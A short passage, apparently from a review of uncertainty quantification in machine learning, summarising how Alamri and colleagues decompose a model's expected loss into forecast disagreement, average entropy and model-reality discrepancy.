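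Alamri and colleagues take a third position, that uncertainty measures follow from the choice of model and loss and need no separate definition. They split a model's expected loss into the disagreement between its possible forecasts, the average entropy of those forecasts, and the discrepancy between the model and reality. A learner can compute the first two terms from its own forecasts, but it needs outside evidence for the third, which is large when all the networks in an ensemble confidently make the same mistake.
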